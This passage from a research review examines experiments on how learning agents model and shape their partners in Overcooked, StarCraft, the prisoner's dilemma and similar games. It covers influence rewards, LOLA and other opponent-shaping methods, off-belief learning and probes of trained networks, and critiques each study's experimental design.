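DJ Strouse and colleagues then showed that the human model was unnecessary for this purpose. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), they trained a set of partners by self-play from different random starting points. They kept copies of each partner from the beginning, middle and end of training, so the set included beginners as well as experts, and trained a single agent to play with all of them. This agent scored higher with both unfamiliar agents and people than the other agents tested, including one trained, like Carroll and colleagues' agent, with a human model. People also preferred playing with it.

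An agent may coordinate well because it has practised with many kinds of partner, whether or not its designers gave it a model of them. This could explain many of the successes attributed to partner modelling. To show that the model helps, an experiment has to compare agents that have one with agents that don't, after training both with the same partners.

Ni and colleagues argue that a single agent trained with many partners tends to settle on a compromise that suits all of them moderately well, so they replace it with a set of specialists. They train ten partners with randomly varied rewards, so that some prefer fetching plates, for example, and others prefer handling onions. They group partners that play well with each other's teammates and train a specialist for each group. They also train a network for each group to predict its members' intentions, such as picking up an onion, and one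 more network on all the groups together. During a game, the program finds the group whose network's predictions about the new partner best match the general network's, and uses that group's specialist. It can switch specialists at every step.

The system was tested with ten new partners in seven kitchens. With a full view of the kitchen, it did at least as well in six of the seven kitchens as a single agent trained with the same partners. With a restricted view, it did so in all seven. The system did worse without the selection.

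The design controls for varied partners but not for network size, training, or memory. Each specialist trained for 40 million steps, so in the kitchen where the program found three groups, the specialists together had about three times as much training as one such agent, and more network capacity. The prediction networks are recurrent, meaning they carry information forward from earlier in the game, and Ni and colleagues describe no comparable memory for the single agent. A fair comparison would use one recurrent agent as large as the whole system and with as much training.

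Other results suggest that recognising the type of partner matters more than attributing intentions to it. When the networks predicted button presses instead of intentions, average scores were only slightly lower. A rival system that used Bayes' rule to choose among specialists scored lower on average but more often picked the same action as the partner's original teammate. The evidence therefore supports the general use of predictive models more than it supports theory of mind.

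None of the test partners was learning during the game, which may be why Ni and colleagues got better results when the program based its choice on a longer stretch of the partner's past behaviour. They point out that a shorter stretch would let the program react faster to a partner that changes strategy. The shorter stretch would be safer for robots A and D.

### Is variety enough?

Saeed Hedayatian and colleagues found that training agents with more varied partners sometimes does not improve coordination, which suggests that variety is not the whole explanation. In their experiment, published in the volume that Alon and colleagues edited, they trained agents with five sets of Overcooked partners, each produced by a different method, and tested them with new partners in six kitchens. One set came from a new method designed to cover as wide a range of behaviour as possible.

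They also tested whether each agent adjusted to its partner. They swapped the partner for another halfway through a game and measured how much the score fell compared with games without a swap. The swap should lower the score if the agent has built up expectations about its partner, but not if it plays the same way with everyone.

| Method for producing partners | Variety of tasks performed | Variance in skill | Loss from swapping partners | Score with new partners |
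|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP (Strouse and colleagues) | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| New method | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The set with the greatest variety of tasks produced the worst agent, which did slightly better when its partner changed. The loss from swapping partners correlated fairly well with success with new partners (rank correlation 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings). Hedayatian and colleagues suggest making partner modelling an explicit aim of training, especially when the partners are very diverse.

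Five sets are too few to establish this, because two random rankings of five items agree at least this well about 12 per cent of the time. The members of the new set also differed much less in skill, so an agent that had practised only with similarly capable partners may have struggled with weaker or stronger ones for that reason alone. The swap test also detects only an *implicit* model. All the agents had recurrent networks and could adjust to a partner from memory, so the result is no evidence that they needed a separate component to do so.

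Other evidence still favours variety among training partners. *PopGen* (2026) calls this diversity the core element behind performance with new partners, and reports that adding a fourth training partner raised scores in Overcooked by 34 per cent. When Ni and colleagues increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in one difficult kitchen, both their system and the single agent improved, but their system improved more. This fits the view that the two explanations are complementary, with varied partners giving an agent something to learn from and a model of partners helping it use what it has learned.

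### MetaMind

In *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026), each agent first trains alone, learning a world model and how to infer the goal and beliefs behind its own actions. It checks each inference by feeding the inferred goal and beliefs into its own policy and seeing whether the same actions result. In a team, the agent applies the same kind of inference to its teammates' actions, predicts what they will do next, and combines the results into a "collective belief" that it uses for planning.

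Cuzzolin similarly recommends that a machine without evidence about others start by simulating them with its own thinking process. But the others may think differently, as the self-play agents' failures with humans illustrate. Wang and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies a teammate's goal if the goal is on a known list and the teammate behaves enough like the agent that differences in their behavior do not hide the differences between goals. They describe the model as causal, but it predicts a teammate's response to something new only to the extent that the teammate resembles the agent.

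The MetaMind experiments used 13 maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights a battle under limited visibility. All methods trained for the same number of steps on a given map, from 100,000 to 400,000 depending on the map. On every map, MetaMind outperformed a rival world model that also trained without central information, often by a wide margin. On 3s_vs_3z, a map with three units on each side, MetaMind won 95.1 per cent of battles, while the rival won 63.4 per cent.

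MetaMind's results were much closer to those of MARIE, a world model that pools the agents' information during training. MetaMind did better on nine maps and worse on four. Its largest lead was 8 percentage points (80.4 against 72.4 per cent), and every lead was smaller than the standard deviation of MARIE's results on that map. Matching MARIE without pooled information is an achievement, but the comparison does not isolate the contribution of theory of mind.

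The experiment's settings also cast doubt on that contribution. On nine maps, including the one with the largest lead over MARIE, the agents had only one category of goal, so there were no goals to tell apart. On the three maps for which Wang and colleagues list more than one category, MetaMind led by only 2.3 to 2.6 points. Inferring teammates' beliefs might still have helped, but the paper reports no results for a version of MetaMind without the theory-of-mind component, and it does not report matching the size of the networks.

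In a second test, the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from a different training run. This is the corridor problem of robots A and D. Averaged across eight maps, the median win rate was 62.7 per cent for MetaMind and 25.9 per cent for MARIE. However, MetaMind could adjust its inference to the new teammate using a short record of the teammate's actions, and the paper describes no such adjustment for MARIE. MetaMind's large gain may come from the chance to adapt, and MARIE might have closed some of the gap if it had the same chance.

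### When agents should infer less

Agents sometimes fail to coordinate because they infer too much from each other's moves. Suppose that a loader can see whether a truck has arrived at the north or south dock, but a carrier cannot. The pair earns 1 point if the carrier goes to the correct dock. The loader can flash a lamp without losing points, or give up 0.2 points to open a shutter that lets the carrier see the truck.

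A pair trained by self-play will probably learn a code. In some pairs a flash means north and in others it means south, but every pair earns 1 point each time. If the two codes are equally common and the robots change partners at random, new partners share a code only half the time and earn 0.5 points on average. Each carrier has an accurate model of its old loader, but half the carriers go to the wrong dock when they use that model with a new loader.

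Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). Each agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, for example at random, but plans ahead as if the partner will play well from now on. A carrier that assumes the loader flashed at random can learn nothing about the truck from a flash, so it ignores the flash. An open shutter shows where the truck is, whatever the loader's reason for opening it. The loader therefore learns to open the shutter, and any loader and carrier trained this way earn 0.8 together, even at their first meeting.

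Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Self-play agents tend to develop private codes for the hints and fail with partners from other training runs. Off-belief agents from separate runs scored nearly as well together as they did with their original partners. Designers can also repeat the training, using the policy from each round as the reference policy for the next. The agents then add useful conventions in the same order, so separately trained agents still understand each other.

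These agents need a model of their partners to work out what a move reveals, but the model is deliberately wrong about how the partner chose its moves. Boutilier's earlier work on conventions also made a deliberately wrong assumption, that the partner was fixed. In both cases, agents coordinate because they share a simple assumption, and a more accurate model of one partner could make them worse at working with the next.

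The remedy suits groups whose designers can agree on a training method, but it suits existing communities less well because their conventions carry information. For example, where drivers flash their headlights to give way, a self-driving car that treats every flash as random will keep waiting even though the other driver has yielded.

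## Experiments that give agents a model of their effect on others

A driver who flashes his headlights is trying to change what another driver does. To use the signal well, he needs to know how people respond to it, and predicting what they usually do at that junction is not enough. Several groups of researchers have given learning agents this kind of knowledge. Some agents estimate how a partner's next move depends on their own, and others estimate how their own policy affects what the partner learns. These experiments come closer to the 2021 conjecture than those with purely predictive models, because the agents represent how others respond to them.

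### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for changing what other agents do next. An agent's reward at each step is

r = αe + βc,

where e is the reward from the task, c is the agent's influence, and the researchers choose the weights α and β. To compute c, one takes the probabilities of the partner's next moves after the agent's actual move a, and compares them with their average over all the moves the agent might have made:

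c = Σ p(b | a) · ln[p(b | a) / p(b)], summed over the partner's moves b.

Here p(b) is the average, which weights each alternative by the agent's probability of choosing it. If the partner would have behaved the same way whatever the agent did, c is 0. An agent with several partners adds up its influence on each.

In the corridor, the attentive B goes in 10 per cent of cases when A goes, and always goes when A waits. If A goes half the time, B goes in 55 per cent of cases overall. A's influence when it goes is

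0.1 × ln(0.1/0.55) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.45) = 0.45,

and its influence when it waits is ln(1/0.55) = 0.60. The inattentive B goes in 19 per cent of cases whatever A does, so A has no influence on it. A could choose well under many interventions without learning which B it faced, but it cannot compute its influence without learning this.

The formula does not measure whether influence helps anyone, and it favours unusual moves. If A goes 90 per cent of the time, its influence on the attentive B is only 0.03 when it goes but 1.66 when it waits. Going earns 1.1 points more than waiting, yet if α is 1 and β is above about 0.7, A would do better to wait. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence without cooperating, and that the outcome may depend on the task and the weights.

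In a simple trial, the influence was benign. One agent was locked in a box, and another could either let it out or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. Agents trained without the influence reward never opened the box. Those trained with the reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, and their influence spiked when they did.

### Three experiments with apples

The main experiments used groups of five agents in two simulated worlds where each apple is worth 1 point. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a river, and they cannot pick apples while they clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, as in the patch that Ríos and colleagues studied. In both worlds, an agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others. This was each group's total reward at the end of training:

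| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through moves | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence computed with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |
| Earlier method: agents averse to unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |

In the first experiment, the training program computed influence by reading the partners' policies directly. Only some agents received the influence reward, and they moved first at each step so that the others could react. Groups whose agents saw each other's moves but received no influence reward did better than groups of ordinary agents, but not as well as groups in which some agents received the reward.

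In one Cleanup group with a single influencer, the influence reward led that agent to use its movements as a signal. It moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there was an apple outside their field of view.

The second experiment added messages. Agents chose what to send with the help of the influence reward, but chose their other actions only to get apples. Jaques and colleagues reasoned that a listener would react to a message only if this helped it get apples, so speakers could gain influence only by being informative. Consistent with this, the agents that messages influenced most also tended to earn more across 100 training conditions (correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). Because the agents met repeatedly, a liar would have lost its influence over time, but Jaques and colleagues point out that one-off encounters may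 not discourage lying in this way.

The third experiment is the most relevant to the conjecture, because each agent had to learn its own model of the others. Each agent used a network to predict every other agent's next move from everyone's latest moves and its own view. To compute its influence, the agent replaced its move with alternatives and compared the predictions. It counted only its influence on agents it could see, since its predictions about them were more accurate.

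Jaques and colleagues compared these agents with others that trained the same kind of network but received no reward for influence. Agents that learned to predict each other without the influence reward earned more as a group than ordinary agents did, perhaps because the policy shared part of the network. Adding the influence reward raised the group's reward further.

Both groups had a model of how others respond, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward, which changes the agents' goal. Nobody tested whether agents rewarded only for their own apples would coordinate better if they used the model to plan. A change of goal can also make agents more cooperative without any model of others. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents partly for the apples that the rest of the group collected, the total collected also rose, although some agents got almost none.

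The scores are also limited because they come from the best settings the researchers found, with five training runs each. In Harvest, the researchers discarded runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because the other agents then did unusually well. The version with a learned model beat the earlier method in Cleanup but did worse in Harvest.

### How far the measure is causal

The word "causal" is accurate for the first experiment. The program changed the influencer's move, held everything its partner saw and remembered fixed, and computed the new probabilities from the partner's policy. Jaques and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning because it concerns one particular situation. They say it is a simple case because they had recorded every relevant variable and did not have to infer any hidden circumstances. Robot A did have to infer such circumstances after Tuesday's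 crash.

The learned model has to get the same quantity from observed behaviour, and a hidden common cause could mislead it. Suppose that the carrier sets off just after the loader, and that the loader's model leaves out the dispatcher's radio message. When the loader goes north, the carrier goes north in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent overall. The loader would credit itself with an influence of

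0.82 × ln(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 × ln(0.18/0.5) = 0.22,

although its true influence is zero. It would be collecting a reward for the dispatcher's work.

The error disappears if the model includes what the loader heard. On mornings when the loader hears "north", the carrier goes north with probability 0.82 whichever dock the loader chooses. Jaques and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the model the agent's own view and memory. This meets Schulte and Poupart's condition, because the agent's choices depend only on its view, its memory and chance. The measure would be wrong if the choices also depended on something missing from the model, like the intuitions in Causal Markov Games.

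### Shaping what a partner learns

The influence reward covers a partner's next move, but a partner that learns may react much later. In Fudenberg and Kreps's game, the row player earns 2 if she takes her partner's behaviour as given, and 3 if she sticks to row 1 until he learns to respond to it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method for finding such opportunities.

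An independent learner, which this literature calls a *naive* learner, changes its policy in the direction that would earn more against its partner's present policy. A LOLA learner assumes that the partner is about to take a naive learning step, and chooses the direction that would earn more after that step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies, V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected rewards, and η the size of the partner's learning step. LOLA adds this term to the naive learner's direction of change:

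η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 benefits from a change in agent 2's policy. The factor ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ describes how a change in agent 1's policy alters what agent 2 learns next, so it is a small causal model of agent 2's learning.

In Fudenberg and Kreps's game, let x be the probability that she plays row 1 and y the probability that he plays column 2. The payoffs give

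V₁ = 2 + 2y − x and V₂ = 1 − x − y + 3xy.

A naive learner in her position considers only that she loses 1 point per unit increase in x, so she lowers x and ends up earning 2. LOLA adds the term η × 2 × 3, so the direction of change becomes 6η − 1. If η is above 1/6, she raises x instead. Once x is above 1/3, he starts learning to play column 2, which is what she wants. If she believes he learns more slowly, with η below 1/6, she lowers x as a naive learner would.

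Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player averages −1 a round if both always cooperate and −2 if both always defect. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA learners nearly always reached the equilibrium of choosing heads half the time, and naive learners never did.

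This is the clearest evidence so far that agents can do worse without a causal model of others. Both kinds of learner could choose from the same policies and compute the exact effect of small policy changes on their own reward. LOLA also used the partner's payoffs and an assumption about how the partner learns. The finished agent did not need this information, since its policy was just five numbers that a designer who knew about tit-for-tat could have written down.

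The benefit also depended on how much information each agent had about the other's policy. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid and gain 1 point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses 2 points when the other picks up a coin of its colour. Naive learners took every coin they could. LOLA learners that could read each other's policy parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 per cent. Agents from different designers would usually have to rely on such estimates.

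### From assumed learning rules to experience

LOLA is inconsistent when both agents use it, because each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its partner without adapting in return. LOLA's added term can even push the agents away from a stable outcome they had already reached. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA tries to remove the inconsistency, while Stable Opponent Shaping blends LOLA with a more cautious rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

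*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a 2022 method that drops the assumed rule for how the partner learns. The method treats a series of games as one long game, in which the partner updates its policy between rounds. The agent receives the total reward from the series, so it can discover by trial and error which behaviour makes its partner learn something useful. What the agent finds out about its partner's learning is implicit in its own policy.

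*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that works with more than two agents. It changes how an agent evaluates each action. The agent gives extra weight to actions that benefit its partners if its past actions have turned out better than expected, and to actions that harm its partners if its past actions have turned out worse. The method adds a term for each partner, so it still concerns individuals rather than society as a whole.

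Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, gave agents a memory that spans many games so they could observe their partners learning. The agents had no access to their partners' policies or learning rules. A naive partner typically learns from a batch of games at once, so any single move has very little effect on its learning, but that effect shows up in all the later games of the batch. The new method weights both facts correctly. When the researchers trained the same network with the older model-free rule, the whole group ended up defecting. An agent may therefore have all the experience it needs to learn how it affects others and still fail because its training method weights that experience badly.

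### Extortion

An agent that can shape what others learn may use this ability to exploit them. Meulemans and colleagues found that their agents did this when trained with naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

The following policy, made up for illustration, shows how extortion works:

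| Outcome of the last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 0.5 |
| Only the partner defected | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A partner that always cooperates earns 0.43 points a round on average, while the extortioner earns 1.29. If the partner always defects, it soon earns nothing because the extortioner permanently stops cooperating. A naive learner therefore does best by cooperating on these unfair terms.

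Extortion can also be a step towards cooperation. Two extortioners playing each other would eventually both defect forever, so each would gain by cooperating more. When Meulemans and colleagues let two trained extortioners learn from playing each other, both became cooperative. Agents trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware players learned to extort the naive ones and cooperate with the others, without being told which was which. In groups of only learning-aware agents, everyone defected. The researchers explain that without naive players, the agents don't see anyone learn within a series of games, so they cannot discover that a conditional policy such as tit-for-tat makes others more cooperative.

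The same analysis explains why LOLA worked. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real partner, which is also trying to shape others. The agent therefore prepares for both naive learners and learners that shape others. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA agents look many steps ahead, both agents tried to extort each other and earned little. Predicting more of the partner's learning made the outcome worse because each agent treated its partner as naive throughout.

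One reply from supporters of shaping to the charge of exploitation is that the exploited agents may still benefit. In Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner averaged −1.54 against a LOLA learner, lower than its partner's −1.28 but higher than the −1.99 it got with another naive learner. In a two-player version of Cleanup, Meulemans and colleagues' agents got naive partners to do more than their share of the cleaning, yet those partners earned more than they did with the other learning methods tested.

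This reply does not cover games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained copies of a small language model to shape one another, and reported that the models successfully exploited their opponents in matching pennies as well as in the prisoner's dilemma. The same method improved coordination in a game where two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it.

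Foerster and colleagues also replied that exploitation need not turn into an arms race. They built an agent that expected its partner to use LOLA and tried to shape it accordingly. Against a LOLA learner, this agent did worse than an ordinary LOLA learner would, averaging −1.17 rather than −1.04. But it could improve its policy only in small steps, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

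*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) accepts that people could use shaping for good or bad, and argues that research is needed to prevent misuse. It also reports that shaping tended to produce more prosocial results than naive learning in more complex simulated worlds. The replies make a good case that shaping can lead to cooperation, but the outcome depends on who else is in the group and what the game rewards.

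One agent can also exploit another while the two coordinate well, in the sense of avoiding collisions. Once robot A has taught a naive B to wait in the corridor, they no longer crash, although A earns three times as much as B.

### Cooperation without a model of the partner's learning

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can learn to cooperate without special machinery for modelling how their partners learn. The agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma and could remember the whole game. Half of their games were against another learning agent. In the other half, the partner followed a fixed policy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents could tell which kind of partner they had only from its moves.

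The experiments used two learning methods. One trained a network to predict the whole course of a game, including the partner's moves, and used it to simulate the results of possible actions. The other was a standard algorithm that treated the partner as part of the environment. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate, in tests with ten training runs each.

Weis and colleagues trace this to the steps that Meulemans and colleagues had found. Practice with varied partners teaches an agent to work out what kind of partner it has and adjust during the game. This leaves it open to extortion, because its partner can steer it. In a separate test, the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extortioners then trained together, they pushed each other towards cooperation. Each agent thus played both roles from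 the earlier experiments, as a learner that others could shape within a game and as one that gradually learned to shape others from one game to the next.

Two changes to the training made the agents defect. One was to remove the fixed partners, along with the preliminary training on games between them. The other was to tell each agent at the start of the game which fixed policy its partner had, or that the partner was another learner. This information is as good as a perfect model of the fixed partners, yet it made the outcome worse. An agent that already knows what kind of partner it has doesn't need to infer this from the partner's moves, so it never learns to adjust to them in the way that lets others steer it towards cooperation.

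The result with the standard algorithm is a counterexample to the idea that self-interested agents need an explicit causal model of others to learn to cooperate. It is also evidence that designers cannot assume that more knowledge of partners will improve cooperation. However, Weis and colleagues tested only a two-player, two-action prisoner's dilemma. The agents also had to infer something about their partners to adjust to them, so they may have relied on an implicit model to cooperate. The agents' success depended on a training pool that the researchers designed to make such inference worthwhile.

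### Causal models of the task

In the experiments on influence and shaping, "causal" refers to one agent's effect on another. The Modena group's experiments used causal models in Pearl's sense, with explicit diagrams, but the diagrams described each agent's own task.

Briglia and colleagues had each agent first act at random and record its observations, actions and rewards. Each agent then applied the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, to its own records. The algorithm removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once it accounts for other variables, then works out the direction of the remaining links where it can. The researchers allowed the reward to be an effect of other variables but not a cause.

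The agent then used the diagram to score its actions by expected reward and filter them while it learned a policy. For example, if going through the corridor had an 80 per cent chance of earning 3 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 6, that action would score 1.2. The filter removed actions with scores in the bottom quarter. If any actions scored in the top quarter, it kept only those.

Briglia and colleagues tried the filter with three algorithms on three tasks, and averaged the results over ten runs. In navigation, each agent has to reach its own goal without hitting the others. In flocking, the agents circle a target as a group while avoiding obstacles. Give-way, the corridor task, takes the most cooperation. Independent Q-learning (IQL) trains each agent separately, VDN trains agents through a shared reward, and QMIX involves the closest collaboration in training. The filter had these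 effects on overall reward:

| | Navigation | Flocking | Give-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IQL** | better | worse | worse |
| **VDN** | no clear gain | better | better |
| **QMIX** | no clear gain | better | better |

The unfiltered algorithms already scored close to the maximum, leaving little room for improvement. Results on more detailed measures were also mixed. In navigation, the filter brought agents closer to their goals with IQL and VDN but not with QMIX. In flocking, it reduced QMIX's collision penalties, which Briglia and colleagues take as a sign that causal models could make learning safer. The worst combination was IQL in give-way, which paired independent learners with the most cooperative task.

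Briglia and colleagues suspect that most of the failures arose because each agent built its model alone while the others were also changing. The way they collected the data supports this. An agent that learns about the corridor while every robot moves at random builds a model of random behavior, which is out of date once the others start learning.

The causal models may also have been poor. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers divided continuous measurements into a few ranges, then scored how well models built from this simplified data matched more detailed data. The best score was 0.44 for flocking, 0.15 for navigation and 0 for give-way. The score multiplies four measures of quality, so a 0 on any one of them makes the whole score 0. The filter still helped VDN and QMIX in give-way, but it is hard to credit those gains to accurate causal knowledge. The filter may have helped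 simply by narrowing the choice of actions.

None of these results directly tests the 2021 conjecture, because the diagrams link an agent's own actions to its observations and reward but have no variable for another agent's decisions. Neither the improvements nor the failures therefore show whether agents benefit from causal models of others. Briglia and colleagues suggest that agents could plan interventions together, exchange data, or join their separate diagrams through shared variables. A direct test would add the partners' actions to the same diagrams and compare the two versions in give-way.

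## Studies of trained agents that were given no model of others

Weis and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train agents that had no component for modelling their partners, yet the agents learned to cooperate. The agents behind several famous results from 2018 to 2021 also lacked such a component. Those results show how well agents can do without a built-in model of others, but the agents may have learned one during training. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks to find out.

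### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders gain 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. The seekers must stand still for the first 40 per cent of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents get no reward for using the objects.

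At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps away and locking them before building anything. Baker and colleagues expected progress to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

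The hiders also learned to divide the work, often with each bringing a different box to the building site. During the preparation time, teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more than a lone hider. The gain is modest for two or three times as many hiders, although a game had at most nine boxes to lock.

### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play a team game in which each side tries to steal the other's flag and carry it home. The agents saw only the screen and the game points, and the map changed every game. They had no access to models of other agents and could not communicate outside the game.

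On maps that were new to everyone, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of people did. Two professional game testers practised against one pair of agents for twelve hours but won only a quarter of the games. Fast, accurate shooting explained only part of the agents' success, since they still won more often than people after the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level.

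Jaderberg and colleagues also concluded that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met, because a team of one person and one agent sometimes beat a team of two agents. The mixed team won only 5 per cent of these games, and a strong agent might have won those with little help from the person, so this is weak evidence of cooperation.

### Independent learners on standard tests

Independent learning had a poor reputation in cooperative tasks because of non-stationarity. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues challenged this view in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), using PPO, a common algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one round of training. With a limit of 20 per cent, an agent that chooses an action with probability 0.5 has no further incentive to raise that probability above 0.6 or lower it below 0.4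 in that round.

With this algorithm, independent learners matched or beat more elaborate methods on several difficult maps. Without the limit, the agents did badly on all six maps tested, and slowing their learning did not have the same effect as the limit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the limit prevents disastrous policy changes and so reduces some of the harm from non-stationarity. If so, agents can cope with learning partners without predicting what those partners will learn.

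Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, considered those results weaker overall than QMIX's. In their own tests, independent PPO won more than 80 per cent of battles on 22 of 23 StarCraft maps. They also tested a version with an *evaluator* that sees the whole battlefield. An evaluator is a second network that estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation. The training program uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The finished agents do not need the estimates, so the evaluator can use information that the agents lack.

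The all-seeing evaluator made little difference on most StarCraft maps. In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, it made almost no difference with two players (23.9 points, against 24.0 for independent learners) but helped with five (23.0 against 20.8). Information about the other players therefore helped more in the larger group, although only the training program used it.

Independent PPO does not solve every coordination problem. In a stag hunt that penalised agents for hunting alone, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' agents settled for a worse outcome, much as Claus and Boutilier's learners settled for 7 points instead of 11. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that StarCraft is easier in this respect because a battle lasts many steps, so the agents can coordinate gradually instead of all switching at once.

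PPO has since become a common way to train groups of agents, and researchers have turned to studying how these agents behave with unfamiliar partners and what their networks encode.

### What the agents had instead

The agents had other advantages that could make up for the lack of a built-in model:

| | Memory | Networks | Evaluator's view in training | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hide-and-seek** | yes | one, shared by all agents | everything | 380 million games before seekers rode boxes |
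| **Capture the flag** | yes, at two speeds, plus a separate store | 30 different agents | what the agent had seen | 450,000 games |
| **StarCraft** (Schroeder de Witt and colleagues) | the last four observations on most maps | one, shared by all agents | what the agent had seen | about 10 million steps |

A shared network can partly replace a model of others. If the two robots in the corridor run the same network, and it has learned that the northbound robot goes first, they will always agree on who waits, although neither can predict what the other will do. They need some way to tell their roles apart, or they will keep making the same choice, like the robots at the charging points. Sharing was not essential in hide-and-seek, where agents with separate networks went through the same six stages but needed more training.

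The agents needed large-scale training. In one set of runs, they took 132 million games to learn to lock the ramps away, and they never learned to do this when the researchers used a quarter as much data per training update.

### Probes, and how they can mislead

Researchers usually look for an implicit model by training a *probe*. They freeze the agent, let it play many games, and record its network's activity along with some fact about its partner, such as the partner's goal. They then fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to predict the fact from the activity, and test it on games they did not use for fitting.

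Jaderberg and colleagues tested which of 200 yes-or-no facts about the game their agents' neural networks represented. They found one artificial neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was spread across the network, but by about 200,000 games the single neuron represented it.

*IRumAI* (2026) describes an agent that plays the card game rummy. A probe of the agent's network ranked the cards the opponent might be holding, and its top 13 included 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's hand than the top 13 from a method that treated every unseen card as equally likely. The agent had evidently learned something from the opponent's play. But rummy players sometimes take a card that everyone can see, and remembering those cards would explain part of the gain.

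A successful probe shows that information is present, but the agent may never use it. Suppose that robot A's network has two internal units. The first, u₁, is 1 when the corridor lamp shows A green and 0 when it shows red. The second, u₂, is 1 when B is carrying a load and 0 when it is not, because A's camera happens to pick this up. The network goes with probability

1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 4u₁ + 0u₂ − 2.

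A therefore goes 88 per cent of the time on green and 12 per cent on red. A probe can read from u₂ with perfect accuracy whether B is loaded, but A does not use this information. If a researcher switches u₂ from 1 to 0 while the lamp is green, A still goes 88 per cent of the time, but switching u₁ instead lowers this to 12 per cent.

### Do the networks encode intentions?

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) studied three agents trained to cover three landmarks without colliding. The agents could see each other's positions but had no memory. After training, the researchers used probes to try to predict each agent's final landmark from the activity in another agent's network.

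The first probes scored very well because each agent had developed a favourite landmark. One agent went to the same landmark in 99 per cent of successful games, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues removed this shortcut by retraining the agents with their roles shuffled before each game. The probes then predicted the other agents' destinations correctly 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They did better with the network's first layer than with the raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to read.

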